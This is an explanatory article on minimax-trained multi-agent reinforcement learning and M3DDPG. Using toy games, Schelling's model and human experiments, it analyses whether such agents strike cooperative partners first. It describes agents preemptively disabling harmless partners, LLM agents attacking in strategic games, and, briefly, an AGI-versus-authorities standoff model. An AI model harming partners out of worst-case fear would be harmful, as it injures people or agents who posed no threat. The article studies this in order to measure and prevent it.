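# How reinforcement-learning agents trained for the worst case behave with cooperative partners

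## What worst-case training is and what could go wrong with a friendly partner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment, and each one's reward depends on what the others do. The designer therefore has to decide what an agent should assume about the others during training. One family of methods assumes the worst. The designer picks a set of ways the other agents might behave, and training searches for the policy (the rule by which the agent acts) that earns the most reward when the others behave in whichever of those ways is worst for it. Researchers call this "minimax" or "maximin" training. M3DDPG, a 2019 algorithm, applies it to agents that run on neural networks.

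A robot trained for the worst case will lose less when a teammate's motor fails or an attacker takes the teammate over, provided its training covered that case. But most teammates are neither broken nor hostile, and the robot may have only one policy for all of them. With a harmless partner, that policy might merely waste some reward or, worse, disable the partner before the partner has done anything.

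### Two cooks in a kitchen

A widely used test of teamwork between agents is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks move around a small grid of counters, onions, pots and dishes, and both receive the same reward when they deliver a finished soup.

Such a kitchen can be modeled as a Markov game. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) brought this model into the field from game theory. A Markov game has a set of states, a transition function, and a set of actions and a reward function for each agent. In the kitchen, the state includes where the cooks stand, what they hold and what is in the pots. At each step both cooks choose an action simultaneously, and the transition function gives the probability of each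 possible next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in a given state. The return is the sum of future rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so that a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. $J(\pi,\sigma)$ is the first cook's expected return when it follows policy $\pi$ and its partner follows policy $\sigma$.

A best response to σ is a policy π that maximizes $J(\pi,\sigma)$. If the partner fetches onions, the best response may be to stay by the pot and plate the soup. But if the partner also stays by the pot, the same policy produces no soup.

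Designers often train agents through self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself or with partners that learn alongside it. Cross-play pairs the agent with partners from separate training runs, and scores can be much lower there. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) uses a tiny game to show why. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid. Every step carries a 1-point penalty, and both agents earn 3 points for each step on which they occupy different green cells. One training run may settle on "red goes up, blue goes down" and another on the reverse. If the red agent from one run is then paired with the blue agent from the other, both head for the same cell, even though each worked well with its own training partner.

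Jha and colleagues trace the problem to incentives. In a competitive game, self-play keeps rewarding an agent for exploiting its opponent, so the opponents it meets keep changing. In a cooperative game, neither agent gains by trying a new convention once the pair has found one that works, so their behavior stops varying.

### The two objectives

Side by side, the ordinary objective and the worst-case objective look like this:

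$$\text{ordinary:}\quad \max_{\pi}\; J(\pi,\sigma_0) \qquad\qquad \text{worst case:}\quad \max_{\pi}\;\min_{\sigma\in U}\; J(\pi,\sigma)$$

In the ordinary objective σ₀ is whatever partner training supplies. It may be a copy of the agent, or the designer may replace the single partner by an average over a pool of them, as Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, do for their kitchen agents. The worst-case objective has no average in it. For each candidate policy π, the inner minimum finds the partner in the set *U* that leaves the agent with the least, and the outer maximum picks the policy for which that least is greatest. (Some designers minimise the worst-case regret instead, which measures each return against the most that the same partner would have allowed.)

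The set *U* is the uncertainty set. It can hold every possible partner policy, but designers usually draw it around a starting point:

$$U_\varepsilon=\{\sigma : d(\sigma,\sigma_0)\le\varepsilon\}$$

Here *d* is a measure of distance between policies, and ε is the perturbation budget, the furthest the imagined adversary may move the partner from its current behaviour. When ε is zero, the worst-case objective equals the ordinary one. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) uses the same construction for uncertainty about the environment, giving each agent its own set of possible environment models centred on a nominal model.

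A budget can also limit how often a partner misbehaves. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers three kinds of misbehaving partner. Some act at random, as they might after an actuator fault, some take the most damaging action available, and some are trained by reinforcement learning to lower the team's reward. In some settings every agent misbehaves with a small probability, and in others one agent does so with a large probability. The partner trained to lower the team's reward misbehaves all the time.

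A made-up kitchen game, played once, shows the budget's effect. The first cook can rely on its partner to bring onions, or it can cook alone. The partner either fetches onions or stands in the way.

| First cook's return | Partner fetches onions | Partner blocks the way |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the partner | 10 | 0 |
| Cook alone | 6 | 5 |

Suppose the partner normally fetches onions and the adversary may make it block with probability up to ε. Relying on the partner then guarantees 10(1 − ε), while cooking alone guarantees 6(1 − ε) + 5ε, or 6 − ε. The two are equal at ε = 4/9. When ε is smaller, worst-case training changes nothing and the cook relies on its partner. When ε is larger, the cook works alone, and with a perfectly helpful partner it earns 6 instead of 10. The cook has no way to attack its partner preemptively in this kitchen, so training cannot produce a policy that does so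 at any ε. What an agent learns to guard against, and how, depends on the game and the set of partner behaviors the adversary can choose from as much as on the minimax objective.

### Where the assumption came from, and where it fits

Littman wrote his 1994 algorithm, minimax-Q, for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In such games, how well a policy does can depend heavily on the opponent, so he followed game theory and judged each policy by the opponent that makes it look worst. Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each state and takes the largest. Minimax-Q keeps an estimate $Q(s,a,o)$ for each pair of own action *a* and opponent's action *o*, and values a state by

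$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{o}\,\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a,o).$$

The maximum is taken over probability distributions because a predictable player can lose every time. In rock, paper, scissors, the solution is to play each move with probability one third, which guarantees an expected score of zero.

Littman tested minimax-Q on a simple soccer game played on a four-by-five grid. After a million steps of training, he froze the policies and trained a new challenger against each. The two minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against these challengers, while the two ordinary Q-learning policies won none. Against an opponent that moved at random, all four policies won over 99% of their games. But of the two policies that had trained against that opponent, the Q-learner finished 11,300 games in 100,000 steps and the minimax-Q policy finished only 6,500. Littman's explanation was that the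 minimax-Q policy chose its moves with an idealised opponent in mind. The size of the gap means little, because a random opponent is not a cooperative partner and minimax-Q had not fully converged. Still, this is an early measurement of conservatism, the return an agent gives up with harmless partners or opponents in order to be safe against harmful ones.

Worst-case training also has roots in problems with one agent and no opponent. Robust reinforcement learning, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) traces to two 2005 papers, is for designers who are unsure how the environment works and want a policy that does well under the least favourable model in a set. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this too as a zero-sum game, in which one player picks the policy and the other picks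 the environment. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to several agents by adding an imaginary player, "nature", that works against each of them. They distinguish this from robustness to changes in the other agents' policies. The distinction matters for friendly partners because partners, unlike nature, have aims the designer can misjudge. Planning for dangerous floors makes a robot walk slowly, which hurts nobody, but planning for hostile colleagues may lead it to act against them.

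In a zero-sum game, the pessimism is accurate. The opponent's return is the negative of the agent's, so a competent opponent pursuing its own interest will minimise the agent's return. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) also distinguishes common-reward and general-sum games. Common-reward games are at the opposite extreme from zero-sum games. The agents share one reward, as the two cooks do, so a partner that minimises the agent's return also minimises its own. In general-sum games, the rewards may overlap in any way, and the most damaging partner may or may not gain from the damage. Outside zero-sum games, then, designers assume the worst case as a precaution against faults, attackers or ignorance of the partner's aims, rather than as a prediction of what a sensible partner will do.

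Littman acknowledged that the zero-sum restriction "makes it impossible to consider important phenomena such as cooperation". In the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) judged that minimax-Q can be extended to general-sum games but is "no longer well motivated" there. Years later, in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman doubted whether anyone can meaningfully solve the general-sum case at all.

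His own later attempt, *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (2001), splits the assumption in two. As Shoham and colleagues present it, the "foe" rule values a state exactly as minimax-Q does, while the "friend" rule takes the maximum over both agents' actions:

$$V_{\text{friend}}(s)=\max_{a,\,o}\,Q(s,a,o)$$

In the made-up kitchen, an agent using the friend rule computes a value of 10 and relies on its partner, while an agent using the foe rule computes a value of 5 and cooks alone. Neither formula accounts for the partner's past behavior. Even after watching its partner fetch onions a thousand times, an agent using the foe rule still computes values as if the partner will choose the most damaging option.

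### What a worst-case-trained agent might do to a friend

The mildest possibility is that the agent earns less reward. In a cooking game, for example, it might cook alone, take longer routes, and never leave a dish where its partner could take it. The clean return, the reward the agent earns when nobody is adversarial, measures this directly, and many papers on robust training report it.

An agent may also fail to respond to cooperation. For example, its partner puts an onion within reach and waits by the pot, but the agent acts as if the counter were empty. Detecting this requires comparing the agent's behaviour with and without the overture. The score is not enough, because an unresponsive cook can score well by working alone, and a responsive one can score poorly because it is clumsy. Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using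 reinforcement learning*, describe two competing objectives that an agent must balance before it can reach profitable compromises: limiting its losses and playing well given its current beliefs about the other players. A pure worst-case objective addresses only the losses. The policy's inputs can also prevent a response, since a policy that depends only on the current state cannot reward a partner's past cooperation unless the state includes a record of it.

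The most serious possibility is preemptive hostility, where the agent harms or disables a partner that has done nothing hostile, in order to remove its ability to do harm. For example, an agent cooking with a partner might trap the other cook in a corner to keep it from spoiling the soup.

Measuring it requires an observable test for each part of the definition. The agent's action counts as harm if it clearly lowers the highest return the partner could still reach, compared with what the partner could have reached had the agent stood still. The partner has "done nothing hostile" if none of its actions up to that step lowered the agent's prospects in the same sense. "In order to" is harder to test, because action probabilities don't reveal an agent's purpose. But an experimenter can remove the partner's means of doing harm, train again by the same method, and see whether the attacks stop.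 Attacks that served only to forestall a threat should stop, while an agent that grabs the last onion because the onion is worth something will keep grabbing it.

The count should also be compared with a baseline from agents with ordinary training in the same game, because aggression has causes other than worst-case training. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves* (2025), two agents learned to move around a shared space while avoiding each other. One became aggressive, and the other learned to work around it.

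Low cross-play scores, meaning low scores with partners an agent did not train with, do not by themselves show that worst-case training has harmed cooperation. In the original Overcooked experiments, self-play agents trained without an adversary did very well with themselves, but with a model of human play they did significantly worse than agents designed for that model. Mismatched conventions are enough to cause such a drop. In the 2026 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, separately trained cooks stood in the same spot below a pot, holding an onion, and some preferred to step left while others went for the pot. Stastny et al. (2021) make a similar point about negotiation, where agents may each have learned to reach agreements but favour incompatible ones. In Jha and colleagues' grid game, the low scores came from narrow training. When the starting and goal cells were randomised, plain self-play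 agents scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners, on a scale where a perfect responder gets 0.955. Varying the environment is not always enough, however. In a foraging game that Zhang and colleagues tested, agents trained with varied environments but not varied partners scored about half as much as agents trained with both. According to *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), naively applying some adversarial methods to cooperative games also gives agents an incentive to sabotage their own task.

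Even visible damage to the partner's work can result from unfamiliarity with the partner's goal rather than hostility. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had trained with partners who cooked only onion soup, the efficient choice under the game's reward. When paired with a human who disliked onions and was making tomato soup, the agent spoiled the soup because it had never trained with anyone who wanted tomatoes.

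An agent's return can also hide harm to its partner. In a general-sum game, a first strike may greatly harm the victim without harming the attacker, so an agent that disables every partner could still earn an excellent return. To detect this, an experimenter has to record what happened to the partner and when.

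## A small game in which planning for the worst means striking first

The cook in the made-up kitchen could protect itself only by working alone, but in another made-up game the agent can attack. Two salvage robots share a site, and each carries a cutter that can disable the other. They act once, at the same moment, and each either holds or strikes. If both hold, they finish the job together and score 4 each. A robot that holds while its partner strikes scores −10. A robot that strikes is safe, but it loses the shared job and takes a penalty for attacking, so it scores −1 whatever its partner does.

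| Robot's return | Partner holds | Partner strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 4 | −10 |
| Strike | −1 | −1 |

Both robots face the same payoff table. Mutual holding is the best outcome for each robot. It is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither robot gains by changing its own policy alone. If the partner holds, striking lowers a robot's return from 4 to −1. Mutual striking is an equilibrium too, because if the partner strikes, striking returns −1 and holding returns −10. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt or an assurance game. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses one to model a standoff between human authorities and an artificial general intelligence, with one peaceful equilibrium and one in which both sides attack.

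When the uncertainty set contains every possible partner, the worst partner for a robot that holds is one that strikes, which leaves the robot with −10. Striking guarantees it −1. A robot that holds with probability *h* averages −1 − 9*h* against a striker, so any chance of holding lowers the guarantee. If worst-case training finds its optimum, the robot always strikes. With a partner that always holds, it then gets −1 instead of the 4 it would get by holding, and the partner gets −10.

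This is preemptive hostility. The partner has done nothing, and the robot would have been better off leaving it alone. If the designer removes the partner's cutter and retrains the robot, the only partner left in the set is one that holds, so the robot holds too.

Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, separate two motives for attacking in games like this. Greed is the gain from catching a peaceful opponent off guard, written μ, and fear is the loss from being caught off guard, written *d*. Relative to the peaceful outcome, each robot loses 5 by attacking, μ is zero and *d* is 14. The robots therefore strike only out of fear.

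### How much the adversary may change the partner

Suppose instead that the partner normally holds, but the adversary can make it strike with probability up to ε. Holding now guarantees an expected 4(1 − ε) − 10ε, or 4 − 14ε, and striking still gives −1. The robot strikes when ε exceeds 5/14, about 0.36. If being struck gives −100 instead of −10, holding guarantees only 4 − 104ε and the threshold drops to 5/104, about 0.05. The threshold drops because an attack would do more harm, even though the partner is no more likely to attack.

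The economist Thomas Schelling worked out this kind of threshold during the Cold War. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players can be driven into a fight that neither wants. His example in the later book version, Schelling (1980), is an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. In his model, each player has a known probability *P* of attacking when it should not, whether from irrationality, a mistake or payoffs that the other side has misjudged. Holding remains the better choice as long as

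$$\frac{P}{1-P} < \frac{\text{cost of wrongly attacking}}{\text{cost of wrongly holding}}.$$

A robot loses 4 − (−1) = 5 by striking a partner that would have held, and −1 − (−10) = 9 by holding against a striker. The ratio is 5/9, so the limit is again *P* = 5/14.

The two thresholds agree because the robot trained with budget ε acts exactly like an ordinary return-maximizer that assigns probability ε to its partner striking. A designer might choose ε = 0.4 as a generous safety margin, without believing that partners attack nearly that often, but the resulting robot acts as if each partner had a 40% chance of striking.

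In Schelling's model, both players attack if either probability is above the limit, and neither attacks deliberately if both are below it. Schelling had instead expected mutual suspicion to build up gradually, with each player's fear adding to the other's. Raising ε also has an all-or-none effect on the robot, so a designer who tests a few small budgets and sees no aggression has learned little about slightly larger ones.

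Over a long game, a small budget per turn can add up to a large chance of attack. Schelling also considers players who take turns, where the chance of at least one attack in *n* turns is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. If *P* is 1% per turn, that chance passes 5/14 at the 44th turn. If the robots' payoffs arrive only at the end, a robot whose partner will have 44 or more such turns should strike at once, although it would hold if there were only one turn.

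Suspicion can still spread when players don't know each other's costs. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each player's cost of attacking is private and drawn at random. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, with μ = 1 and *d* = 14, the 10% of players whose cost is below 1 attack regardless. The other 90% would stay peaceful if they were sure the other side would too. But given a 10% chance of being attacked, anyone whose cost is below 2.3 does better to attack. Once 23% of players attack, the threshold rises to 3.99, then to 6.19, then to 9.04, and then past 10, at which point everyone attacks.

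A robot trained for the worst case can cause something similar without any private information. If its partner keeps learning, the partner can learn to strike too, since that is the best response to a robot that always strikes. The robot's worst-case assumption about its partner then becomes accurate.

### Regret instead of return

Some designers minimize regret rather than maximizing the worst return. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, define the regret of a policy π with a partner σ as

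$$R(\pi,\sigma)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\sigma)-J(\pi,\sigma),$$

the gap between the most that any policy could have earned with that partner and what π earns. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret over the set is smallest.

If the partner holds, the robot's regret is 0 for holding and 5 for striking. If the partner strikes, it is 9 for holding and 0 for striking. A robot that strikes with probability *s* therefore has an expected regret of 5*s* in the first case and 9(1 − *s*) in the second. The maximum expected regret is lowest when the two are equal, at *s* = 9/14, or about 64%. If the feared loss is 100, this probability rises to 99/104, or about 95%.

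Minimizing regret makes the robot less aggressive in this game, but it still sometimes strikes first. With a peaceful partner, the regret-minimizing robot earns 11/14 on average, or about 0.8, which is better than the −1 from always striking but far below the 4 from always holding. Its behavior also changes less abruptly as the budget ε grows. Below ε = 5/14, holding is the best response to every partner in the set, so the robot always holds. Above that, it strikes with probability 1 − 5/(14ε), which is 29% at ε = 0.5 and reaches 64% only when the adversary can do anything.

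The two criteria differ most when every policy scores equally badly with a partner. Villin and colleagues point out that such a partner produces zero regret, so a regret-maximizing adversary ignores it. Suppose the robots' game included a third kind of partner that left the robot with −20 whatever it did. The worst return would then be −20 for both actions, and the worst-case criterion would rank them equally. The minimax-regret policy would still strike with probability 9/14. However, minimax regret is harder to compute because the designer must first find a best response to each partner.

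### An adversary that pays to change the partner

A designer can also let the adversary change the partner as much as it likes and charge it for the change. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, use a charge based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The agent's score for a policy π is

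$$\min_{p}\Big[J(\pi,p)+\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p,\sigma_0)\Big],$$

where σ₀ is the real partner and *p* the imagined one. When τ is close to zero, any change is so expensive that the agent simply maximizes its expected return. As τ grows, changes become cheap and the agent plans for the worst of the actions that its partner actually takes.

For a fixed action with payoff *u*, a standard identity replaces the minimum by

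$$-\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\tau u}\big],$$

with the average taken over the real partner's behavior. Striking is worth −1 at any τ, because its payoff never varies. Against a partner that strikes with probability *q*, holding is worth

$$-\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log\big[(1-q)\,e^{-4\tau}+q\,e^{10\tau}\big].$$

If *q* is exactly zero, this equals 4 however large τ is. The penalty for giving any probability to something the partner never does is infinite, so the robot always holds against a partner that never strikes. If the partner strikes 1% of the time, the ordinary expected return from holding is still 3.86, but the exponential gives the rare strike much more weight. Once τ passes about 0.5, holding is worth less than −1 and the robot strikes. At that point, the adversary would pick a partner that strikes 92% of the time against a robot that holds.

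In that calculation, the robot must choose a single action. If it can randomize, it begins to strike occasionally at τ ≈ 0.29, and by τ = 0.5 it strikes about 43% of the time. These values of τ depend on the scale of the rewards, so doubling every payoff halves them.

The exemption for partners that never strike often doesn't cover learning agents, because neural-network policies usually give every available action at least a little probability, and agents try things at random as they learn. The formula therefore treats a harmless partner that is still exploring as one that occasionally strikes. Making strikes rarer helps only slowly. Cutting their frequency from one in a hundred to one in a thousand raises the threshold for an outright choice only from about 0.50 to 0.77.

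### A partner that needs a reason to strike

Another way to shrink the set is to exclude irrational partners. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* requires the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one policy that the agent could play. In the robots' game, striking is the partner's best response to any robot that strikes with probability above 5/14, so a partner that strikes counts as rational and stays in the set. The agent therefore still strikes, even though the partner would have reason to strike only if it expected the agent to.

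The result is different in a variant where both robots receive the same payoff:

| Return to both | Partner holds | Partner strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds | 4 | −10 |
| Agent strikes | −1 | −2 |

Without the rationality requirement, the worst-case agent still strikes, because its worst return is −2 if it strikes and −10 if it holds. But whatever the agent does, the partner now does better by holding. It gets 4 rather than −10 if the agent holds, and −1 rather than −2 if the agent strikes. With the requirement, the set therefore contains only a partner that holds, so the agent holds too. But the agent will then be unprepared for a partner that strikes because of a fault.

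A shared payoff alone isn't enough, though. If the −1 is changed to −10, a strike by either robot alone is equally disastrous. When the agent strikes, its partner now gets −2 by striking and −10 by holding, so striking passes the test again. The worst-case agent strikes with probability 7/11.

### People in the same game

Psychologists have run experiments with almost the same payoffs. In *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, Liu, Song and Li (2022) gave pairs of students 150 coins each and a red button. Pressing it cost a player 10 coins whatever the other player did, and a player who waited while the other pressed lost 100. If both waited, neither lost anything. By Schelling's formula, waiting is better if the other player presses less than 10% of the time.

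In this game, 56.5% of the students pressed their button. When only one player in the pair had a button, 32.4% of those players pressed it. Their partners had no way to harm them, as the test for preemptive hostility requires, so the drop suggests that fear explains part of the pressing in the original game. Fear can't explain why the 32.4% pressed, but some of them may have done so because the instructions described the button as a way to protect one's coins.

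In the experiment that introduced the game, almost half of the players pressed when both could, but only one in 26 did when the partner had no button. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017) report those figures in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* and describe a follow-up that cut the damage of an attack from 1,000 yen to 500 while leaving its cost at 100. Of 176 students, 19.3% attacked, compared with about 30% in a similar part of the earlier study, where the loss was larger. The comparison is loose because these were separate experiments, but a smaller feared loss should make attacks rarer.

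Liu and colleagues then added a blue button, which cost both players 10 coins and prevented any further attack. When both players were armed, 46.4% chose the blue button and only 13.0% the red one, so most of those who wanted protection chose the option that spared the other player. An agent trained only to maximize its own worst-case return could settle on either button, because both guarantee the same loss of 10 coins and its objective ignores the other player's loss.

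### When to expect a first strike, and what one move leaves out

Worst-case planning leads to a first strike only if the agent can disable its partner at a smaller loss than the one the strike prevents. The uncertainty set must also include an attack, and if there is a budget or a charge, that attack must have enough weight to change the agent's choice. Even then, a defense with a smaller loss can make the strike unnecessary. If the robots also had a shield that blocked the cutter and left its user with 0 whatever the partner did, a worst-case planner would choose the shield, and neither robot would be harmed.

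The robots move once, never meet again and can't talk, so the game leaves out most of what keeps real partners from attacking each other. Baliga and Sjöström show that when greed is rare enough, letting players exchange messages before they move can support an equilibrium in which both sides almost always stay peaceful, even though everyone attacks without messages. The messages don't themselves affect payoffs, but they work because different types of player have reasons to send different ones. A robot that plans for every possible partner wouldn't benefit from them, because those partners include some that promise peace and then strike.

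Messages also reduced attacks in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), where pairs of language-model agents chose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. Without communication, 65% of games ended in an attack, compared with 42.5% with public messages. Unlike in the robots' game, attacking a peaceful opponent gave the best payoff, so greed was a motive as well as fear. When the agents knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in an attack.

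Repeated play would also let an agent learn from its partner's past behavior, but an agent that uses a fixed uncertainty set or Littman's foe rule ignores it.

If a struck robot could still hit back, striking would no longer guarantee the −1 that makes it attractive. But any weapons that let a robot retaliate would also let it attack. In the model in *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk*, adding weapons always favors peace when both sides have the same information, but it can make cooperation easier or harder to sustain when their information differs.

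In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) considers an agent that wants to survive as long as possible and has located a known attacker. In a three-step example with nobody else around, striking gives the agent 2.63 expected steps of survival and doing nothing gives 1.91. But an unseen third party might punish the strike, or might have dealt with the attacker anyway. Without assumptions about such third parties, striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice only if the chance that one of them acts is at most 0.445. When the agent looks two hundred steps beyond the first, that limit falls to 0.039.

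## M3DDPG: training against perturbed actions of other agents

Each salvage robot had only two actions, so reading along one row of a table was enough to find its most damaging partner. A robot that sets motor forces has infinitely many actions, as do its partners, and each choice can matter many steps later. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) adapts worst-case training to this setting. Its algorithm, M3DDPG, shifts the partner's chosen action slightly in the direction that hurts the agent most, then trains the agent against the shifted action instead of searching for the most damaging partner.

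### The algorithm it modifies

M3DDPG modifies MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which Lowe and colleagues published in 2017. MADDPG trains two neural networks for each agent, an actor and a critic. The actor takes the agent's own observation *o* and outputs an action $a=\mu(o)$, such as a force. The critic estimates the future return. It is "centralized", meaning that it takes every agent's observation and action as input. The critic is needed only in training, so a trained agent acts on its own observation alone.

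If an agent treats its partners as part of the environment, the environment seems to change whenever a partner learns. The centralized critic addresses this problem by taking the partners' actions as inputs, so a change in how they choose those actions no longer looks like a change in the environment.

With one partner, whose action is *b*, the critic is a function $Q(x,a,b)$, where *x* stands for all the observations. MADDPG stores past steps and trains on random samples of them. For each sampled step, with reward *r* and next observations *x′*, it computes a target

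$$y = r+\gamma\,Q'(x',a',b').$$

Here *a′* and *b′* are the actions that slowly updated copies of the two actors would choose next, and *Q′* is a similar copy of the critic. Training moves $Q(x,a,b)$ toward *y*. It also adjusts the actor's weights to raise $Q(x,\mu(o),b)$, where *b* is the partner's action from the stored step.

### Adding the worst case

Li and colleagues put a minimum over the partner's action into both updates. The target becomes

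$$y = r+\gamma\,\min_{b'}Q'(x',a',b'),$$

and the actor now learns to raise $Q(x,\mu(o),b^*)$, where *b\** is the partner action that makes this value lowest. With several other agents, the minimum covers all of their actions at once, including those of teammates. Because each target builds on earlier ones, the critic comes to estimate the agent's return if the others were hostile at every future step. Littman's minimax-Q has the same minimum, but it can also choose a random mixture of actions. M3DDPG's actor outputs a single action, so it can't protect itself as a player of rock, paper, scissors does.

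Computing the minimum exactly is intractable because the critic is a nonlinear network and the actions are continuous. Even an approximate search at every update would be too slow. Li and colleagues borrowed a shortcut from research on classifiers, where adversarial training shifts each input slightly in the direction that most increases the error. They treat the critic as a straight slope near the partner's current action and take one step downhill:

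$$b^*\approx b+\hat\varepsilon,\qquad \hat\varepsilon=-\alpha\,\nabla_b Q(x,a,b).$$

This needs only one extra gradient computation. The step length α acts as the perturbation budget. When α is zero, M3DDPG is the same as MADDPG. A very small α leaves the agent far from the true worst-case solution. A large α moves the partner's action outside the range where the linear approximation holds, and the agents may fail to learn good policies. Li and colleagues chose α from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

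A fixed α made training unstable because the size of the gradient changes as the agents learn. Li and colleagues therefore also proposed a version that keeps only the gradient's direction, $\hat\varepsilon=-\alpha\,g/\lVert g\rVert$ with $g=\nabla_b Q$, so that every step has length α. This was still unstable in some hard games, possibly because a step of fixed length can be too large for a small action. A third version multiplies the step by the size of the partner's action, $\lVert b\rVert$.

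Each of the other agents can have its own perturbation size, α. Li and colleagues write that, ideally, only competitors would need perturbing, but that adding smaller perturbations to collaborators improved the policies further. One possible reason is that a teammate that is still learning never repeats its actions exactly, so an agent that tolerates small deviations works better with it. If so, the benefit comes from tolerating ordinary variation and is little evidence of how the agent would behave if it expected sabotage.

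### One update with numbers

Suppose two robots are moving a crate. Each chooses a push between −1 and 1, and a negative push drags the crate backwards. In the current state, the first robot's critic is

$$Q(a,b)=2ab-a^2,$$

so pushing together pays and effort has a cost. The stored step has the partner pushing with *b* = 0.6, and the first robot's actor currently outputs *a* = 0.5.

MADDPG computes the slope of *Q* with respect to the robot's own action, 2*b* − 2*a* = 0.2, and trains the actor to push harder. M3DDPG first computes the slope with respect to the partner's action, 2*a* = 1. With α = 0.1, it lowers the partner's push by 0.1, to 0.5. The slope with respect to the robot's own action is then zero, so the actor does not change.

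M3DDPG also lowers the critic's target. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the next state has the same *Q* and the same two pushes. MADDPG's target is 1 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 1.315, while M3DDPG's is 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 1.225 because the imagined partner pushes less.

If the partner keeps pushing at 0.6 and this *Q* stays fixed, the first robot eventually settles on a push of 0.6/(1 + 2α).

| Training | Robot's push | Return when the partner pushes at 0.6 |
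|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (MADDPG) | 0.600 | 0.360 |
| α = 0.001 | 0.599 | 0.360 |
| α = 0.01 | 0.588 | 0.360 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.350 |
| Exact worst case over all pushes | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the full worst-case objective. However hard the robot pushes forward, the most damaging partner drags the crate backwards with full force, so the robot does best not to push. With a helpful partner, the robot in this example loses at most 3% of its return at the values of α that Li and colleagues tried, but all of it under the full worst-case objective.

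### Matches against opponents

Li and colleagues tested M3DDPG in four games from the particle world, a simple two-dimensional simulation in which agents move around landmarks. Each game sets a cooperating team against one adversary. In covert communication, Alice sends Bob a message encrypted with a key that the eavesdropper Eve lacks. In keep-away, two agents try to reach a landmark and push the adversary off it. In physical deception, two agents spread out over two landmarks so that the adversary can't tell which one is the target. In predator-prey, three slow predators chase a faster prey.

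The researchers trained both sides with M3DDPG and with MADDPG, then played the teams against each other from a fixed set of 2,500 starting configurations. In all four games, the cooperating team scored highest when it was trained with M3DDPG and the adversary with MADDPG, and lowest when the algorithms were swapped.

The second test was closer to a true worst case. In these games an adversary normally has its own goal, which may not be to lower the team's reward. Li and colleagues froze each trained team and trained a new adversary from scratch, rewarding it with the negative of the team's reward. Against these adversaries, the M3DDPG teams kept more reward than the MADDPG teams in all four games.

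Both tests measure protection against opponents. The M3DDPG agents in each cooperating team had trained together under the same assumption. Li and colleagues never paired an M3DDPG agent with a friendly teammate from a separate training run, so their results don't show whether it would respond to such a teammate's cooperation or harm the teammate first.

### A low score in cooperative navigation

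The best-known evidence that M3DDPG is too pessimistic for teamwork comes from Wang and Wu (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies*. One of their three games was cooperative navigation, in which agents share a reward for covering landmarks and lose reward when they collide. M3DDPG scored worst there, behind MADDPG and Wang and Wu's own method, which trains several policies for each agent and selects one during play. They attributed this to M3DDPG's assumption that all the other agents act adversarially, which they considered unrealistic in a fully cooperative game.

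However, their version of M3DDPG was also pessimistic about the weather. They had added wind to the game, with one calm condition and two in which the wind blew from different directions. They trained MADDPG for its average return over the three conditions, but trained M3DDPG for its return in the worst one:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{c,\,b}\;J_c(\pi,b),$$

where *c* is the wind condition and *b* stands for the other agents' actions. A policy built for the worst wind can do poorly in the other two even if it trusts its partners completely. The experiment can't separate the two kinds of pessimism. Wang and Wu also report the results only as charts, with normalized bars for the final scores and a plot of average reward during training, so the exact size of the gap is hard to read off. As in Li and colleagues' tests, each team in this game consisted of agents trained together by one method, so the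 low score isn't a measurement of how M3DDPG agents treat unfamiliar partners.

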